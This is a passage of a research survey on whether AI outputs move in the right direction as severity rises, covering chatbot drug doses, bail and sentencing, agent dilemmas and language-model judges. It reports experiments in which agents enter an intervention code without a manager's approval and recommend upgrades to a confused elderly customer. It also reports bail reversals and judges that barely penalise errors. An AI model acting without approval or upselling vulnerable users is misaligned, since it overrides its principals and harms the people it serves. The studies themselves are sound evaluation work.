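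The closest evidence is about whether chatbots recommend the same dose when given the same prompt. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues gave three cases of patients with kidney injury to the free versions of six chatbots (*User Beware*, 2026). Each investigator also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times in separate sessions. For identical prompts, the highest recommended daily dose exceeded the lowest by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, and 469% for ChatGPT. The largest difference was 1000%, meaning one dose was eleven times another. With this much noise, comparing one answer about strong kidneys with one about weak kidneys would reveal little. A tester would have to ask each question many times and compare the medians.

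One of their follow-up questions is nearly an order test. It concerns a two-year-old who is on a machine that filters her blood but still produces urine. After the chatbot recommends an antibiotic dose, the user asks how to adjust it if she stops producing urine. The new dose should be no higher than the old one. But, as with forecasts made in a single conversation, the chatbot could pass merely by lowering its previous number, and the word "adjust" suggests a change. The published comparison of doses covers only the first answer to each case, so it doesn't show how the chatbots handled the follow-up.

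Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, studied real variation in kidney function among 100 elderly patients. In October 2024 they asked four chatbots whether the patients' medicines needed adjusting, and scored 1,600 answers for quality. Scores tended to be lower for patients with weaker kidneys, with correlations of −0.22 for ChatGPT, −0.26 for Microsoft's Copilot and −0.36 for Scite, a research assistant. These correlations don't show whether the recommended doses changed in the right direction with kidney function. They also come from comparing different patients. Those on the most drugs had somewhat weaker kidneys on average, so longer drug lists may have lowered the scores too. Changing one patient's kidney function while keeping the drug list fixed would separate the two explanations.

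Comparing models with each other also needs no answer key. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Evidence-Informed Guidance on Cannabidiol Use* (2026) measures how far each model's recommended dose is from the average of all the models tested. This can identify an unusually aggressive or cautious model, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. An order test could detect a shared mistake if that mistake puts two patients in the wrong order.

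Clinical rules about body weight also sometimes break monotonicity. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates kidney function from age, sex, weight and a blood test, and the estimate is proportional to weight. In an example from *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote two programs for the same woman, who weighed 61.0 kilograms and had a body mass index of 25.2. The program written with detailed instructions used an "ideal" weight of 52.8 kilograms, while the one written without them used her actual weight, which makes the estimate 16% higher.

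Suppose a clinic uses actual weight below a body mass index of 25 and ideal weight from 25 upwards. A woman of the same height who weighs 60.3 kilograms is just below the threshold, so the clinic uses her actual weight. If she gains 0.7 kilograms, the clinic switches to her ideal weight of 52.8 kilograms, and her estimated kidney function falls by 12%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would fail a test that requires the estimate to rise with weight. The violation would still be worth investigating, since gaining 0.7 kilograms doesn't reduce kidney function by 12%, but the fault would be in the clinic's rule.

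## Sentences, bail decisions and moral judgments that should follow severity

The rule that punishment should rise with the seriousness of the crime is a norm. Neither logic nor biology prevents a court from breaking it by jailing a shoplifter for longer than an armed robber. A tester who relies on the rule therefore needs to know why people hold it and which numbers it puts in order. Some people defend it by what offenders deserve and others by how penalties affect offenders' choices, and these two justifications sometimes conflict.

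### Desert and deterrence

In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch starts from the difference between a fine and a tax. Both take money, but only a fine expresses blame. A court that punishes one crime more severely than another therefore expresses more blame for it, which is unfair to the offender unless the crime was worse. From this he derives *ordinal proportionality*, the principle that similar crimes should receive similar sentences and more serious crimes should receive heavier ones. The first requirement is an invariance constraint, and the second is a monotonicity constraint.

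Ordinal proportionality doesn't settle how long any sentence should be. For von Hirsch, whether a typical armed robber deserves two years or three depends on the penalties for other crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* points out that a court could satisfy a purely ordinal rule with fines from $1 to $100 for all crimes, or with prison terms from 40 to 60 years. The rule would therefore allow a $100 fine for murder or 40 years in prison for littering.

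The argument from deterrence goes back to the eighteenth century, when Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham held that graded penalties give someone set on breaking the law a reason to choose the lesser crime. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calls this *marginal deterrence*; without it, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000.

In Stigler's model, offenders respond to the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Marginal deterrence requires this expected penalty to rise with the gravity of the offence, whereas desert requires the penalty itself to rise. Suppose the police catch one in ten people who steal $500 and half of those who steal $2,000, and that thieves keep the money either way. To cancel the average thief's gain, the fine has to be $5,000 for the smaller theft but only $4,000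 for the larger one. The expected penalties of $500 and $2,000 are in the right order, but the fines are not. Stigler concludes that penalties and the chances of punishment should both rise with the gravity of the offence, but marginal deterrence by itself doesn't require both to rise. A tester who counts the two fines as a violation is therefore relying on desert.

Deterrence theory also allows equal penalties for acts of different severity. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that some very minor acts should go unpunished, even though they differ in harm.

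How much weight a criminal record should carry is more contentious. Von Hirsch favours a modest discount for first offenders that shrinks with repeat convictions and eventually disappears, after which another conviction adds nothing to the sentence. A judge who sentences by predicted risk gives the record far more weight, because it is the factor most strongly correlated with future offending. Both approaches generally satisfy the weak constraint that a longer record should never lead to a shorter sentence, but von Hirsch's would violate a strict constraint that every further conviction must lengthen the sentence.

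### The federal sentencing table

Federal judges in the United States start from a grid that puts sentences in an explicit order. They sentenced 61,678 defendants under the federal guidelines in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. The grid has 43 rows for offence levels and six columns for criminal history categories, and each of its 258 cells gives a range in months. Here are five rows and four columns from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025).

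| Offence level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33–41 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 51–63 |
| 21 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 57–71 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 51–63 | 63–78 |
| 23 | 46–57 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 70–87 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 63–78 | 77–96 |

Moving down or to the right never lowers either end of the range anywhere in the full grid. A defendant at level 22 in category II has both a more serious offence and a longer record than one at level 20 in category I, so the two are comparable. The first defendant's range is 46–57 months, which is higher than the second's 33–41 months, as it should be.

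Dominance alone cannot rank a defendant at level 24 in category I against one at level 20 in category IV, because the first committed the worse crime and the second has the longer record. It would allow either of them the longer sentence. The Commission assigns both 51–63 months, in effect treating four offence levels as equal to three history categories. Dominance ranks about 59% of the 33,153 possible pairs of cells.

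The order is also weak, meaning that a more severe case can carry the same sentence as a less severe one. In category I, levels 1 to 8 all carry 0–6 months, and level 43 means life imprisonment in every category.

Neighbouring ranges overlap. Congress allows the top of a range to exceed the bottom by at most 25% or six months, whichever is greater (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025), and in the rows above, one extra level raises the bottom by only 10% to 12%. A judge could therefore give 40 months at level 20 and 38 months at level 21, both in category I, and stay within the guidelines. Whether this violates monotonicity depends on what else the judge knew. The ranges leave room for facts that the grid omits, and given those facts, the two defendants may not be comparable. A language model that sees only the level and the category has no such facts, so its sentences should not get shorter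 as either one rises.

The grid needs only two axes because the Commission has already converted many kinds of harm into levels. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offense Conduct* (2025) explains that each crime has a base level, which specific features of the offence raise or lower. For example, one gram of a fentanyl-related substance puts a trafficker at level 14, according to Criminal Legal News' *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. Any other offence that adds up to 14 falls in the same row.

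These conversions change over time. In April 2026 the Commission approved an adjustment for inflation because, according to its *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), a given dollar loss now reflects less harm and culpability than it did when the Commission last substantially revised the amounts. Two fraud sentences are therefore comparable only if the judges used the same edition of the guidelines.

### Two felonies, or a felony and a misdemeanour

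Most people would call two felonies worse than a felony and a misdemeanour, but dominance doesn't rank the two defendants, since each has more of one kind of crime. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) express such judgments as *pairwise monotonicity*, which compares the effects of two different inputs. Let *f*(*k*, *m*) be a model's risk score for a defendant with *k* felonies and *m* misdemeanours, and let *c* be any number of additional crimes.

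| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Individual monotonicity | *f* never falls when *k* or *m* rises |
| Weak pairwise monotonicity | *f*(*k* + *c*, *m*) ≥ *f*(*k*, *m* + *c*) whenever *k* = *m* |
| Strong pairwise monotonicity | *f*(*k* + *c*, *m*) ≥ *f*(*k*, *m* + *c*) for all *k* and *m* |

The weak version suits late payments in credit scoring. A recent missed payment should count for more than an old one, but a tenth recent one may matter less than a first old one, so Chen and Ye compare the two only when a borrower has the same number of each. For crimes they require the strong version, reasoning that another felony is always more serious than another misdemeanour.

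Individual and strong pairwise monotonicity together rank one record as at least as bad as another if it contains at least as many felonies and at least as many crimes in total. Among records with up to three felonies and up to three misdemeanours, adding strong pairwise monotonicity raises the number of comparable pairs from 84 to 109 out of 120. One felony against three misdemeanours remains unranked.

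Chen and Ye trained several models to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data on American defendants. The table shows how much a criminal record adds to the risk score in three of the models.

| Record | No constraint | Individual and weak pairwise | Individual and strong pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| One felony, one misdemeanour | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
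| Three felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Without constraints, a second and third felony lower the score. The model in the middle column corrects this but still scores two felonies well below one felony and one misdemeanour. It satisfies the weak pairwise constraint even so, because a first felony adds 0.33 to a clean record and a first misdemeanour adds only 0.17.

The reversal arises because this model adds up a separate curve for each kind of crime. Its score is *g*(*k*) + *h*(*m*), where *g* is the felony curve and *h* is the misdemeanour curve. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires every step of *g* to be at least as large as every step of *h*. But the felony curve levels off and the third felony adds nothing, so no misdemeanour may add anything either. Since *h* must not fall, it has to be constant. A model of this form must therefore ignore misdemeanours or break the constraint. Chen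 and Ye avoid the problem by fitting a single joint function to both counts.

None of this can be inferred from the error rates. The models, including an ordinary neural network, misclassify between 33.5% and 34.3% of defendants, and the one that obeys the strong constraint misclassifies the most.

Chen and Ye's objection to the reversal is close to Stigler's point about the thief. Under the model in the middle column, someone with one felony who is about to commit another crime gets a lower risk score if the new crime is a felony rather than a misdemeanour. But the score is a prediction, and it can be accurate even when it is unjust. If people with a felony and a misdemeanour reoffend more often than people with two felonies, the corrected model is less accurate about them. The norm that judgments should follow severity applies more directly to what a court does with the prediction.

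Fluri and colleagues had the same concern when they designed their bail experiment. Earlier studies had asked people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues instead asked whether the defendant should get bail. They chose this question because, beyond some point, an extra crime could conceivably lower the true risk of reoffending, whereas releasing someone because of an extra crime would be plainly unfair.

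### Would an extra crime win bail?

The researchers described 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data to GPT-3.5-turbo, giving each one's sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile charges. They asked the model to weigh the relevant factors and then answer yes or no to bail. They then made five worse and five better versions of each record by changing one or two features. They added or removed earlier offences, or swapped the current charge between a felony and a misdemeanour, in some cases from murder to a small theft.

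At temperature zero, the model's answer moved in the wrong direction for 78 defendants (5%). The paper's main text describes these as refusals that changed when the record got worse, but the appendix shows that only three changed from refusal to bail on a worse record, and seven changed from bail to refusal on a better one. In the others, the model said it was undecided, although the prompt demanded a yes or no. A shift from refusal to "undecided" on a worse record is still in the wrong direction, but it is less serious than granting bail because it doesn't release the defendant.

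At a temperature of 0.5, the total fell to 21, with one outright reversal in each direction. Fluri and colleagues report bail results only for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done better.

A judge who tossed a coin for every record would have failed for 97% of the defendants, because each defendant had five comparisons that could reveal an error. These were with the five worse records if bail was refused, and with the five better ones if it was granted. The 5% therefore overstates how often a single comparison went wrong. If most of the 78 defendants had one bad comparison among those five, the rate per comparison was about 1%.

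Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in the prompt, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple rule. For example, a model that refused bail to everyone with more than four convictions would never violate monotonicity in the number of convictions, even if the rule was bad law. But Christakis and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment on simpler neural networks and decision trees, and Fluri and colleagues conclude that very different kinds of model can have similar inconsistencies.

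They also argue that it is unacceptable in a real court if even one defendant would be better off with more crimes. Three cases in 1,560 is about 0.2%, or roughly 200 defendants per 100,000, although a rate based on three cases is very uncertain.

### Agents facing higher stakes

The bail prompts contained little more than a few numbers. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine newer models on dilemmas written in prose. Each model was an *agent*, meaning it could act through a software tool instead of only giving an opinion.

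| Scenario | Action that the researchers counted | What increased over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Entering an intervention code without the manager's approval | Harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
| Smart-home sale | Recommending an upgrade to a confused elderly customer | Price, from an insignificant fee to half the monthly pension |
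| Financial sign-up | Explaining a data policy instead of linking to it | Sensitivity of the data, from name and email to financial details and medical records |

The researchers wrote each level in five wordings and ran each wording 100 times, giving 500 decisions per level for every model. They required only that the rate of the action move in one direction or stay the same as the stakes rose, and they took no position on which action was right.

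To measure this, they compare net movement with total movement. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the rates at the five levels. Total movement *T* is the sum of the absolute changes from each level to the next. Net movement *N* is the absolute difference between *p*₁ and *p*₅. If the rates never reverse direction, *T* equals *N*.

Suppose an agent recommends the upgrade 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 35% of the time as the price rises. Then *T* is 20 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 85 points and *N* is 55 points, so the plain ratio is 0.65.

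Chance inflates *T*, because measured rates wobble even when an agent's true rate is constant. Libert and colleagues therefore subtract *E*, the average excess of *T* over *N* that sampling error would produce if the true rate were the same at every level:

*M* = *N* / (*T* − *E*), where

*E* = √(2/π) × [√(σ₁² + σ₂²) + √(σ₂² + σ₃²) + √(σ₃² + σ₄²) + √(σ₄² + σ₅²) − √(σ₁² + σ₅²)].

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the rate at each level, *p*(1 − *p*)/500. Each square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two rates, and multiplying it by √(2/π) gives the average size of that difference from chance alone. In the example, *E* is 6.8 points, so *M* is 55/78.2, or 0.70.

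The researchers set *M* to 1 if *T* exceeds *N* by no more than *E*. They also ignore any excess of up to 0.8 points. For example, an agent with rates of 90%, 91%, 89%, 90% and 91% has a plain ratio of only 0.2, but its excess of 4 points is below the 4.5 expected by chance, so *M* is 1.

Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9, and every model scored 1.0 on the chemical spill. Llama 3.3 scored 0.57 in the financial scenario. In the smart-home scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often at each price up to the fourth, then more often at the fifth, which is hard to defend on any view of the customer's interests.

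*M* is more lenient than an ordinary monotonicity constraint because it accepts movement in either direction. An agent that became less willing to stop a leak as the harm grew would score 1, and so would an agent that never changed its behaviour. Several models behaved the second way in the chemical scenario, doing what the engineer asked at every level of harm. Libert and colleagues combine *M* with three other measures, one of which measures whether the agent makes the right choice once everyone involved agrees on it. They also warn against using the scores as a reward in training, since the easiest way to raise them may be to follow rigid rules.

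*M* can be too low when an agent's rates barely change. In the example of the steady agent, replacing the 91% at the second level with 92% lowers *M* from 1 to 0.39, although the agent is almost as steady as before. Most models' rates were fairly flat in the financial scenario, so low scores there are weaker evidence of a real reversal than GPT-5.4's change of direction on the upgrade.

The effect of wording was much larger than these reversals. With the stakes held constant, eight of the nine models had at least one scenario in which rewording shifted the rate by more than 50 percentage points, and the largest shift was 99 points. *M* does not measure this effect because it averages the five wordings before checking the order.

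| Wording | Intervenes in a minor leak | Intervenes in a major leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 40% | 60% |

This invented agent intervenes more often in more severe cases, both within each wording and on average. But it intervenes 70% of the time in the minor leak described in wording B and only 30% of the time in the major leak described in wording A. Outside an experiment, two cases are rarely described in matching words, so severity can determine outcomes there only if the agent also meets von Hirsch's other demand, to treat similar cases alike.

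### Sentences in months

Neither experiment asked a model for a prison term. In the closest recent work, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models sentence defendants in cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese court documents. They changed facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and found pervasive inconsistency. This tested invariance, and no published study appears to have run a similar test for severity. With little adaptation of their method, a tester could take the same documents, change the victim's injury from minor to serious, and check that the sentence in months doesn't fall.

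*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2025) describes a statistical model, not a language model, that includes severity directly in its calculation of Chinese sentences for intentional bodily harm. The model begins at a legal starting point and adds an amount for each victim, with separate weights for slight injury, minor injury, serious injury and death. It then adjusts the total for other features of the case and keeps the result within the legal minimum and maximum.

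Limiting numbers to a fixed range can make two sentences equal but can't reverse their order. But the learning procedure limits only the size of the weights, not their signs, so an additional victim could shorten the sentence. Requiring all four weights to be at least zero, and to rise from slight injury to death, would prevent this as long as the other adjustments don't turn the total negative. This requirement would also guarantee strong pairwise monotonicity. Each victim adds a fixed amount however many there are already, so the levelling off that made Chen and Ye's additive model fail can't occur.

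### Disputed rankings and edits that change too much

People disagree about which crimes are worse. Von Hirsch measures seriousness by harm and culpability. He compares different harms, such as those of burglary and assault, by how much they typically damage a person's quality of life. Someone who values privacy or physical safety differently could reach another ranking. Harm and culpability can also rank crimes differently. A careless driver who kills a pedestrian does more harm than a man who deliberately breaks a neighbour's nose, but the driver meant no harm.

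In *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, Brooks (2025) argues that the theory behind the ranking has some problems that cannot be solved without significant changes.

A tester doesn't have to settle these disputes. The man who deliberately breaks two people's noses has done more harm than the man who breaks one, with the same intent, so he ranks as worse under both desert and deterrence. Testing only such dominance pairs leaves out the careless driver, but it keeps the violations convincing to people who hold different theories. Libert and colleagues likewise vary only one kind of stake at a time, because people disagree about how to weigh one value against another.

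A harder problem is that "all else equal" rarely holds in a written description. If a defendant's file lists five convictions instead of four, only a number has changed. But suppose a man hits a stranger once in one story and forty times for no reason in another. The second assault is worse, but the description may also suggest that the attacker was psychotic, which would reduce his blame. An added charge can also move a case to a different court or make a plea bargain possible. A model that gives the lighter sentence in the worse case may be responding reasonably to facts that the tester implied by accident.

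The remedy is to change only one fact and state anything readers might otherwise infer from the change. Both versions of the assault can say that a doctor found the attacker sane and name the same court and stage of the proceedings. Fluri and colleagues told their model to reason only from the information provided. Some of their edits changed two features, but both changes made the record worse. Implied facts don't spoil the comparison if they also make the case more serious. For example, a theft of $50,000 suggests more planning than a theft of $500, and planning makes a theft worse.

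The tester also has to ask about the right outcome, because a more serious charge can raise one number and lower another. Robbery usually means theft with force or the threat of it, so it should bring at least as long a sentence as the theft alone. But the prosecution has more to prove, and the probability that the defendant committed robbery can't exceed the probability that he committed theft. This rule for nested events runs in the opposite direction from the rule for sentences. If a prompt asks only how badly the case is likely to end for the defendant, the two effects mix, and a lower answer for robbery may be correct.

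## Scores from language-model judges as errors are added

A *language-model judge* is a language model that scores or ranks texts, including texts written by other models. Developers use these scores to compare models, select training data and reward models during training. People can disagree about the right score for a text, but adding a factual error to it must not raise its score for accuracy. As with the edited bail records, the tester makes the worse version, so there is no dispute about which is worse.

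### Adding one error at a time

Suppose a judge scores news summaries for accuracy from 0 to 10. A tester starts with a correct summary and changes a date to make a second version. The third version keeps the wrong date and adds a wrong name, and the fourth keeps both errors and adds a wrong sum of money. The judge scores each version in a new conversation. If the scores are 9, 7, 8 and 5, one of the six comparable pairs is a violation, because the summary with two errors scored higher than the summary with one.

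Each version has to keep the errors of the one before it, because otherwise the tester might compare one serious error with two trivial ones, and no rule determines which text is worse. Three possible errors give eight versions of the text, counting the correct one. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one version contains all the errors of the other and at least one more, so the pair is comparable. A chain of four versions that adds one error at a time includes only six of those pairs.

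The versions of a text that a judge scores must differ only in the error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether judges check the steps of mathematical solutions, and makes its edits with a program rather than a language model, which might also rewrite the sentence around the error. One type of edit changes a number in the middle of a solution slightly, such as by adding one or swapping two digits, and leaves the final answer correct.

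However, a program can't determine whether an error matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a further check for errors planted in medical answers. A language model confirms that each error is of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the sentence grammatically. Without the last condition, a judge might lower the score for bad grammar and appear to have caught the medical mistake.

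Defective test items can also lower a good judge's score. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a judge chose correctly on only 61% of a set of Turkish items. After the items were regenerated without stray conversational text and with a separate length budget, it chose correctly on all of them.

The judge also needs enough information to notice the error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compares correct and faulty actions by AI agents that work with electronic health records. Some errors don't show in the agent's final answer, so judges need to see what the record system returned to catch them. A judge that reads only the final answer may therefore give the correct and faulty versions the same score.

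The tester must use the same version of the judge throughout. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. If an upgrade happens between two steps of a test, the text with more errors may score higher only because the judge changed.

### Length and style

The safest way to add an error is to replace a true statement with a false one of about the same length. Suppose a summary makes five claims, three of them true, and the judge scores it by the share of claims that are true. If the tester adds a sentence with two true claims and one false one, the score should rise from 60% to 62.5%, even though the summary now contains another error. If the tester instead replaces one of the original true claims with a false one, the score should fall to 40%.

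Length can also affect scores that are meant to measure something else. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. All seven gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114. If an error makes a text longer, this effect can partly offset the penalty for the error.

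Padding a text can easily change its meaning. A model that Chen and colleagues used to lengthen sentences inserted apparent filler such as "as is well known", which adds the claim that something is well known. For 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength or scope of the claim. A program that blocked such phrases reduced this share to 11%.

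Cautious wording can also change a score. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had language models rate the severity of factual errors from 0 to 4. A manual check of 340 answers that had received a 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. A common case was a correct answer with so many caveats that the judge treated it as uncertain. If a tester inserts an error and removes the caveats in the same edit, such a judge may give the worse answer a lower severity score.

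A control version with an added true sentence helps to separate these causes. Suppose the original text scores 7, the version with the true sentence scores 8, and a version with a false sentence of the same length scores 7.5. The judge took off half a point for the error, but the score still rose because the judge gave a full point for the added sentence.

### The criterion determines the direction

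The same edit can require a higher score on one criterion and a lower score on another. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) give the example of adding relevant detail to a summary, which should lower its concision score but raise its coverage score if the detail was missing.

| Edit | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add an important fact that was missing | Coverage | Must not fall |
| Add an important fact that was missing | Concision | Must not rise |
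| Change only the formatting | Faithfulness to a source | Should stay the same |
| Change only the formatting | Professionalism | May change |
| Replace a true date with a false one | Accuracy | Must not rise |

Adding detail can legitimately raise or lower a single score for overall quality, because the judge has to weigh coverage against concision, just as a patient weighs pain relief against side effects.

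Adding an error can improve a text on some criteria. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932 and that the city celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1982. If the tester changes 1932 to 1923, the article contradicts itself. Changing 1982 to 1973 as well removes the contradiction but leaves the article with two wrong dates. The coherence score may therefore rise at the second step, although the accuracy score must not.

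Making a single error larger raises the same problem. A tester could change the date of the first Moon landing from 1969 to 1970, then 1979, then 1869. Each change moves the date further from the truth, so an accuracy score shouldn't rise. But almost every reader would recognise 1869 as a slip, so it may mislead fewer people than 1979. A judge that scores potential harm could reasonably rate 1869 as the least serious of the three errors.

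A tester should ask the judge to score one criterion at a time. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that when a judge gives several scores in one answer, a general impression affects them all. A wrong date might then lower the score for grammar. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

### Writing tests for each judge

Ludwick and Hsiao automate the choice of edits to suit each judge with SANE, a system published in October 2026 that uses the language model Claude Opus 5 to write tests. SANE starts with six general requirements, including monotonicity and repeatability. For each judge, the model reads the scoring instructions, the code and some sample texts, and lists the abilities the judge needs. It then writes recipes, each with an edit and its expected effect on the score, and applies them to real texts.

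One recipe tests whether a toxicity judge can recognise insults without swear words. The original text neutrally describes a neighbourhood sustainability programme. The edited version adds that a local association functions at about the level of a nursery and should receive its documents in large print with pictures. The toxicity score must not fall by more than a small tolerance for noise.

SANE then checks its own tests by having another model, GPT-5.2, vote three times on each of three questions:

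- Does the recipe fit what the judge is supposed to measure?
- Does the edited text actually make the change that the recipe describes?
- Does the expected effect on the score apply to this particular text?

SANE wrote 133 recipes for judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, and 108 passed the first check. Ludwick and Hsiao then examined ten test cases for each of the 108. Only 71% of the cases made the intended change, so even a strong model often fails to carry out a controlled edit. The expected effect applied to nearly all the cases that did make the change. The final set kept the 77 recipes that had at least six valid cases out of ten.

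The judges' scores violated the expected relation at least once for 31 of the 77 recipes (40%). For coherence, the figure was 4 of 11. A recipe counts if even one of its six to ten valid cases has a violation, so the rate per case may be much lower. If violations were spread evenly, a rate of 5% to 8% per case would produce the same result. Some of the 31 recipes test requirements other than monotonicity, so 40% is not the share of recipes with a reversed order. Each judge scored each text only once, so noise larger than the tolerance could have caused some violations. No person checked whether GPT-5.2 had approved the right cases.

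There is some evidence that the tests measure something useful. Ludwick and Hsiao ran the faithfulness tests on 11 models and compared the pass rates with how well each model recognised unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled collection. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, though with only 11 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. An older test system with a fixed list of edits had a correlation of only 0.10, but its ranking was less precise because it had 55 valid cases to SANE's 165.

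### Ignoring some edits and reacting to others

Chen and colleagues argue that a good judge must change its verdict if and only if an edit alters the property it is judging. Most earlier research tested only whether judges ignore irrelevant edits.

In their experiment, the property was whether a claim went beyond its evidence. One example claim was that a method may improve performance in a particular river basin. Some edits widened the scope, for instance to all basins. Others kept the scope but stated the claim more strongly, for instance by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, tone or word order.

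Three annotators, who didn't know which sentence was the original, judged whether each relevant edit made the claim stronger or broader. The researchers kept the 246 of 288 relevant edits in which most annotators saw the intended change.

The judges graded the claims on a numerical scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to convert the grades into verdicts. A cut-off that makes verdicts change more easily catches more of the relevant edits but also produces more false alarms. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged.

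| Judge | Verdict unchanged after irrelevant edits | Verdict changed after wider scope | Verdict changed after stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
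| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of relevant ones. None of the seven models is among the strongest of 2026, so better judges may change their verdicts after more of the relevant edits.

For all seven judges, widening a claim's scope changed the verdict more often than strengthening its commitment, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% for using a stronger quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some". Both edits are tiny, so their size doesn't explain the difference. Merely reordering a sentence changed the verdict 8.4% of the time, so some of the 21% probably had nothing to do with the hedge.

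Meeting one condition doesn't help a judge meet the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict ignores all irrelevant edits but also misses all relevant ones. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit catches every relevant edit but also reacts to every irrelevant one. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible. They report two numbers for each judge because an average would give both of these useless judges 50%.

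### Flat responses and reversals

A judge that misses an error gives both versions the same score, and a weak monotonicity constraint allows such ties. The judges in the experiment by Chen and colleagues missed about two thirds of the relevant edits, but these misses did not necessarily put any pair in the wrong order. The other third cannot be counted as correctly ordered, because the experiment's measure of sensitivity includes verdicts that change in either direction.

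Four invented judges show why a tester should measure both problems.

| Scores with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors | Pairs in the wrong order | Drop from 0 to 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | 0 of 6 | 6 |
| 9, 9, 9, 8 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 9, 6, 7, 4 | 1 of 6 | 5 |

Only the last judge violates the constraint, so ranking the judges by violations alone would put it last, even though it is far better than the middle two at distinguishing a correct text from one with three errors.

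Several experiments have found that judges' scores fall too little in response to errors. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 23 sets of research files with planted errors. The auditor called the error critical in 22 of them, but its score didn't fall as far as the rubric required. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert graders on students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too many points.

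*The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests that models should list the errors they find and leave the grade to a fixed formula. If the formula subtracts points for every error, adding an error to the list can never raise the grade. But a judge that finds a wrong date when it is the only error may overlook it in a text with three errors, so the order of the final scores still needs testing.

Sensitivity also varies with the kind of damage. *What is Good?* (2026) made passages of literary fiction worse in different ways and measured how far their scores fell. Damaging the vocabulary lowered scores by about 0.4 points with both judges, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Damaging the narrative voice lowered them by 4.5 points with QwQ, although that figure comes from a single run. A judge with this pattern may respond strongly to one series of edits and hardly at all to another, so a tester can't generalise from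 a single type of error.

*LongEval* (2025) comes closest to a full dose-response experiment. It replaced between 10% and 90% of the sections in generated scientific papers with sections from other generated texts. The judge's score for following the content instructions fell from 88% to 52%. A fall is the right direction, but 52% is high for a paper with 90% of its sections replaced. The scores for individual parts, such as the introduction, decreased "overall", which doesn't rule out a rise from one step to the next.

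None of these experiments reports how often each judge's score rises as errors are added to the same text. The evidence that judges react too little to errors is therefore much better than the evidence about how often they score a version with more errors higher.

### Levels that raters cannot tell apart

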